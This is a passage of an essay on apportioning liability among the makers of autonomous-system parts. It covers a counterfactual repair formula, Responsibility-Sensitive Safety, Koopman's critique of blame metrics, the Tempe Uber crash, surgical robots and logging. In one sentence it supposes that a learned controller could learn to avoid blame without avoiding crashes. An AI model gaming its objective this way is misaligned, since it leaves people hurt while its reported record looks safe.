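Repairing either sensor removes the failure, and each repair is worth 170, so the speedometer's maker and the radar's maker each bear half the liability. The control unit was also faulty, but its maker pays nothing because repairing it would have left the output at 410.

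The result depends on the failure threshold set in the contract. If 215 counted as a failure, repairing one sensor would not be enough, because 220 is still too high, but repairing any two of the three parts would be. The formula would then assign about 49% of the liability to each sensor maker and about 2% to the control unit's maker. The firms should therefore agree on the threshold before an accident, when nobody knows who will benefit from it.

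Real specifications usually allow a tolerance. Aryan and colleagues account for this by correcting a faulty reading only to the nearest permitted value, so a supplier is not liable for error within the tolerance. In one example, the speedometer reads 4 above its permitted range and the radar reads 1.5 above its own. Correcting both readings prevents the failure, but correcting either one alone does not, and the speedometer's maker bears about 80% of the liability.

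Aryan and colleagues prove that a part that met its specification always gets a share of zero. They also prove a result that keeps the search small. For example, if a car crashes only when both its braking system and its lane-changing system fail, no group needs to mix parts from the two. Even without this result, the search stays manageable if the contract limits group size. A system with 14 parts has 16,384 possible combinations, but only 469 groups of one to three parts.

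Aryan and colleagues compared their shares with Shapley values, an established method from game theory that averages each part's contribution over all combinations. They tested randomly generated systems of 5 to 14 parts, 1,000 for each size. The two methods agreed exactly in at least three quarters of cases. With groups of up to three parts, they placed more than a fifth of the total liability on different parts in at most 7.3% of cases. These percentages are the proportion of cases with a large disagreement, although Aryan and colleagues call them p-values and read them as showing no significant difference. In a dispute over €1 million, such a disagreement would move more than €200,000.

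The test systems were also much simpler than a robot. All were linear, and none had feedback. A cart does have feedback, because its command at one step changes what its sensor measures at the next. Engineers could represent this feedback by treating each step as a separate set of parts, but the model would quickly become large.

To repair a part in the model, investigators need a specification that determines what the part should have output, and a neural-network controller seldom has one. The simplest solution is to specify that the controller may output any command, as the cart's contract does. The controller's developer then never bears a share of the liability, and the constraint module's supplier takes on more of the risk. That supplier should charge for the added risk or limit its promise to the events its proof covers.

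### When every part met its specification

If every part met its specification, replacing any group of parts with their specifications does not remove the failure, so every part's contribution is zero. The formula cannot scale these zeros to add up to 1, so it gives no division. The same happens if an outside cause, such as extreme weather, would have led to the failure even if every part had met its specification.

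The crate that slides off during hard braking is such a case, because every part worked as specified. The injured visitor still has a claim, and in practice the integrator would pay, since the missing raised edge was a flaw in its own design. Aryan and colleagues leave design flaws to future work.

The wording of a specification can therefore decide who is liable. Suppose the cart hits the wall with brakes so worn that they slow it at only 1.5 m/s². If the brake maker promised 2 m/s² for the life of the cart, brakes that met the specification would have prevented the collision, and the brake maker bears 100% of the liability. If it promised 2 m/s² only for new brakes, the worn brakes met their specification, and the formula assigns no liability to anyone. A contract that uses the formula should add a default rule for this case, such as making the integrator pay for design faults.

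### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Before the firms divide a loss, someone has to decide whether their machine or another road user was responsible. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, developed a set of rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It defines safe distances, which situations are dangerous, and what each road user must do in them. A constraint module can enforce the rules on a learned driving controller, and investigators can apply them to a log afterwards.

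Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* describes the safe following distance as a worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates as hard as it can during its response time and then brakes at a reasonable minimum rate. The distance is safe if they still do not collide. As a formula, this is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

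Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b_min is the braking rate expected of the rear car, and b_max is the hardest braking possible for the front car. This is the cart's braking rule with a moving obstacle, whose braking distance reduces the gap the rear car must keep.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m during its response time and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 m to stop, while the front car needs 25 m. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m.

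A situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. From the moment this begins, called the blame time, each car must make a "proper response", usually braking, and a car that fails to do so is responsible for the crash. In the example above, a car that cuts in only 30 m ahead creates the danger and is to blame, but if it merges 50 m ahead and the car behind hits it, the car behind is to blame. Both can share the blame, for example when two cars meet head-on and neither brakes although both had room.

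The parameters largely determine these answers. If regulators expected a braking rate of 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance would shrink from about 40 m to 22 m, and the driver who cut in at 30 m would no longer be at fault. Mobileye leaves the values to the industry, standards bodies and regulators. Somebody should check them, because Mobileye's own example of a pedestrian running at 10 km/h is inconsistent. It gives a safe distance of roughly 15 m, but the stated response time, acceleration and braking rate give only about 5 m. A driver who entered the runner's path 10 m away would be at fault under the 15 m figure but not under the 5 m figure.

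Fixed rules also ignore local habits. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead uses recorded driving to estimate how people share the work of avoiding a collision. The method starts with a control barrier function for the whole traffic situation and splits its condition among the road users. An adjustment then increases one driver's part, such as the rear driver's, and may reduce another's. As long as the adjustments add up to at least zero and everybody does their part, the barrier condition holds and nobody collides. However, human drivers might not do their part, and recorded driving shows what people do rather than what the law requires.

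### Crashes without blame

Mobileye writes that a car following RSS will never initiate a dangerous situation and so will never cause an accident. Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, objects to measuring safety by whether the car causes accidents. A robotaxi that often brakes unexpectedly might have twice as many crashes as a human driver, all from people running into it from behind. None would be its fault, but its passengers would still get hurt twice as often.

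Koopman adds that companies judge blame in their own favour. In one case, a robotaxi turned in front of a speeding car, and people in both vehicles were injured. The company did not count the crash against its car because the other driver was "at most fault". In another, two robotaxis hit the same towed vehicle. The company said the tow truck had positioned it improperly, but later recalled its software. If only blame counts, a learned controller may also learn to avoid blame without avoiding crashes.

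There are still reasons to count blame. A company has limited influence over a driver who hits its parked car, and counting every crash against the company would hide how many of them human drivers cause. RSS also partly meets the objection. Under its rules, when another car cuts in too closely, the car behind is not at fault but must still brake moderately to try to avoid a crash. A car with priority at a junction may not drive into somebody who has already entered it.

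This answers the objection for cut-ins and junctions but not for unexpected braking. Under RSS, the front car may brake at full force at any time, and the car behind is at fault if it was following too closely. A manufacturer whose cars brake for shadows would therefore have a perfect RSS record. Koopman proposes tracking both total harm per mile and at-fault crashes, and having qualified outsiders review how blame is assigned. That seems right for regulators, but blame has to count for more between suppliers, because someone must pay for the damage.

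### The Tempe crash

On March 18, 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving division had added its own driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but the braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what happened in a report.

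Uber's system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was doing 44 mph (71 km/h). It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and could not predict where she was going. It recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent a collision. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

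Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for switching off Volvo's braking. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for which system had priority if both commanded braking. Volvo had helped Uber set up the car so that Volvo's system would switch off. After the crash, Uber resolved both conflicts by changing its radars' frequency and working with Volvo on a priority rule, and both systems then ran together.

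Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with the car's own braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, replicated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

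Aryan and colleagues cite the NTSB's investigation of this crash as an example of the failures they want to apportion, but their formula is hard to apply to it. If the specification of Volvo's braking in this car was "off while Uber's system drives", the braking met it and gets a share of zero. If the specification was Volvo's ordinary one, replacing the disabled function with a working one prevents most of the simulated crashes, and the formula assigns a share to a part that Uber had switched off. Most of Uber's own software also worked as designed, but the design did not consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The formula does not cover design decisions like these. Under rules like the EU directive's, Volvo could argue that the defect came from Uber's design of the finished car, though Volvo's help in setting up the switch-off would weaken that argument.

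The answer for the car as a whole is clearer under RSS. The woman broke Arizona law by crossing there, but under RSS a car must brake for a pedestrian who enters the road at a safe distance, even if the pedestrian doesn't have priority. With the parameters used above, a car at 44 mph needs about 64 m to stop, and the car in the crash was about 107 m away when it first detected her.

No court decided how Uber and Volvo should share responsibility. According to Ryan and colleagues, prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and Uber settled with the woman's family without admitting liability. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for a system's faults. The driver's inattention was a serious failure, and the NTSB found that she could probably have avoided the crash or made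 it less severe. But Uber had stopped using a second operator in each car and seldom checked whether the remaining operator was watching the road. An integrator that disables a supplier's safety function should at least record who approved the decision, why, and what replaces the function.

### Boundaries that surgeons and hospitals set

Sometimes the user supplies part of the specification. With a virtual fixture, the surgeon decides where the robot may cut. If the surgeon draws the boundary 3 mm too far to one side and the cutter damages a nerve inside it, the robot has still stayed within the boundary, as guaranteed. The patient's natural claim is against the surgeon or the hospital, under national rules on negligence.

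The manufacturer may still be liable if its product made the mistake likely. A planning screen that accepts a boundary through a marked nerve without a warning could be defective, because such mistakes are foreseeable. As with the worker who forgot to strap down the crate, the surgeon's error would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. National law would determine what the manufacturer can recover from the hospital.

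A surgeon who relies on a robot also has duties during the operation. In Swiss criminal law, for example, the surgeon must program the plan correctly, know what the robot's warnings mean, watch its movements and be able to finish without it. A surgeon is not negligent if even a careful one could not have intervened in time. Members of a surgical team may normally trust each other to do their jobs properly, but courts have applied this principle only to people. One proposal would extend it to certified robots, so that surgeons would not have to check every small movement. That makes sense for a boundary that the robot has been proved not to cross, as long as the surgeon still checks that the boundary is in the right place.

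Hospitals choose, maintain and configure the equipment and train the staff. A hospital that widens the permitted region in the robot's settings, or skips the calibration the manual requires, breaks an assumption that the manufacturer's guarantee depends on. If a hospital develops its own software to draw boundaries, the directive treats it as a manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The same applies to a warehouse that writes its own software to set the cart's stopping line.

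### The logs that decide such cases

All these methods require information about what passed between the parts. Srinivasan (2026) argues that without a record of each task handoff in a chain of AI agents, an injured person can hardly show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the fault.

In the Tempe crash, Uber's system recorded every detection, classification and planned action, so the NTSB could reconstruct its behaviour to within a fraction of a second. Several Volvo modules also recorded the car's movements, and investigators checked that the two sources agreed where they overlapped. But the Volvo module that controlled emergency braking recorded nothing about that function, because it was off. Investigators could find out what it would have done only by simulating or repeating the crash.

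For the cart, a useful log would contain:

- each sensor reading, with the time
- the learned controller's command and the command that the constraint module sent to the brakes
- the cart's measured speed and deceleration
- the software versions and settings, including the assumed braking rate
- any safety function that was off, and who switched it off
- every change to a boundary, with the time and the person who made it

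Even this may not be enough to test the distance sensor. To replace it with its specification, investigators need the true distance at each moment, which a faulty sensor would not have recorded. If the cart hit the wall, they can work backwards from the point of impact using the number of wheel turns, provided a separate sensor recorded them. For a boundary that a surgeon traces by hand, they would need the camera images of the trace as well as the boundary the software stored, since the stored boundary can differ from the trace by several millimetres.

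The firms also need access to each other's records. The directive's disclosure rules, which let courts protect trade secrets, apply when an injured person sues. When the integrator later seeks recourse from a supplier, national law governs what each side must hand over. A supplier that wants to rely on its written assumptions should therefore have a contract that gives it a right to the logs and requires the integrator to keep them at least until the time limit for recourse claims expires.
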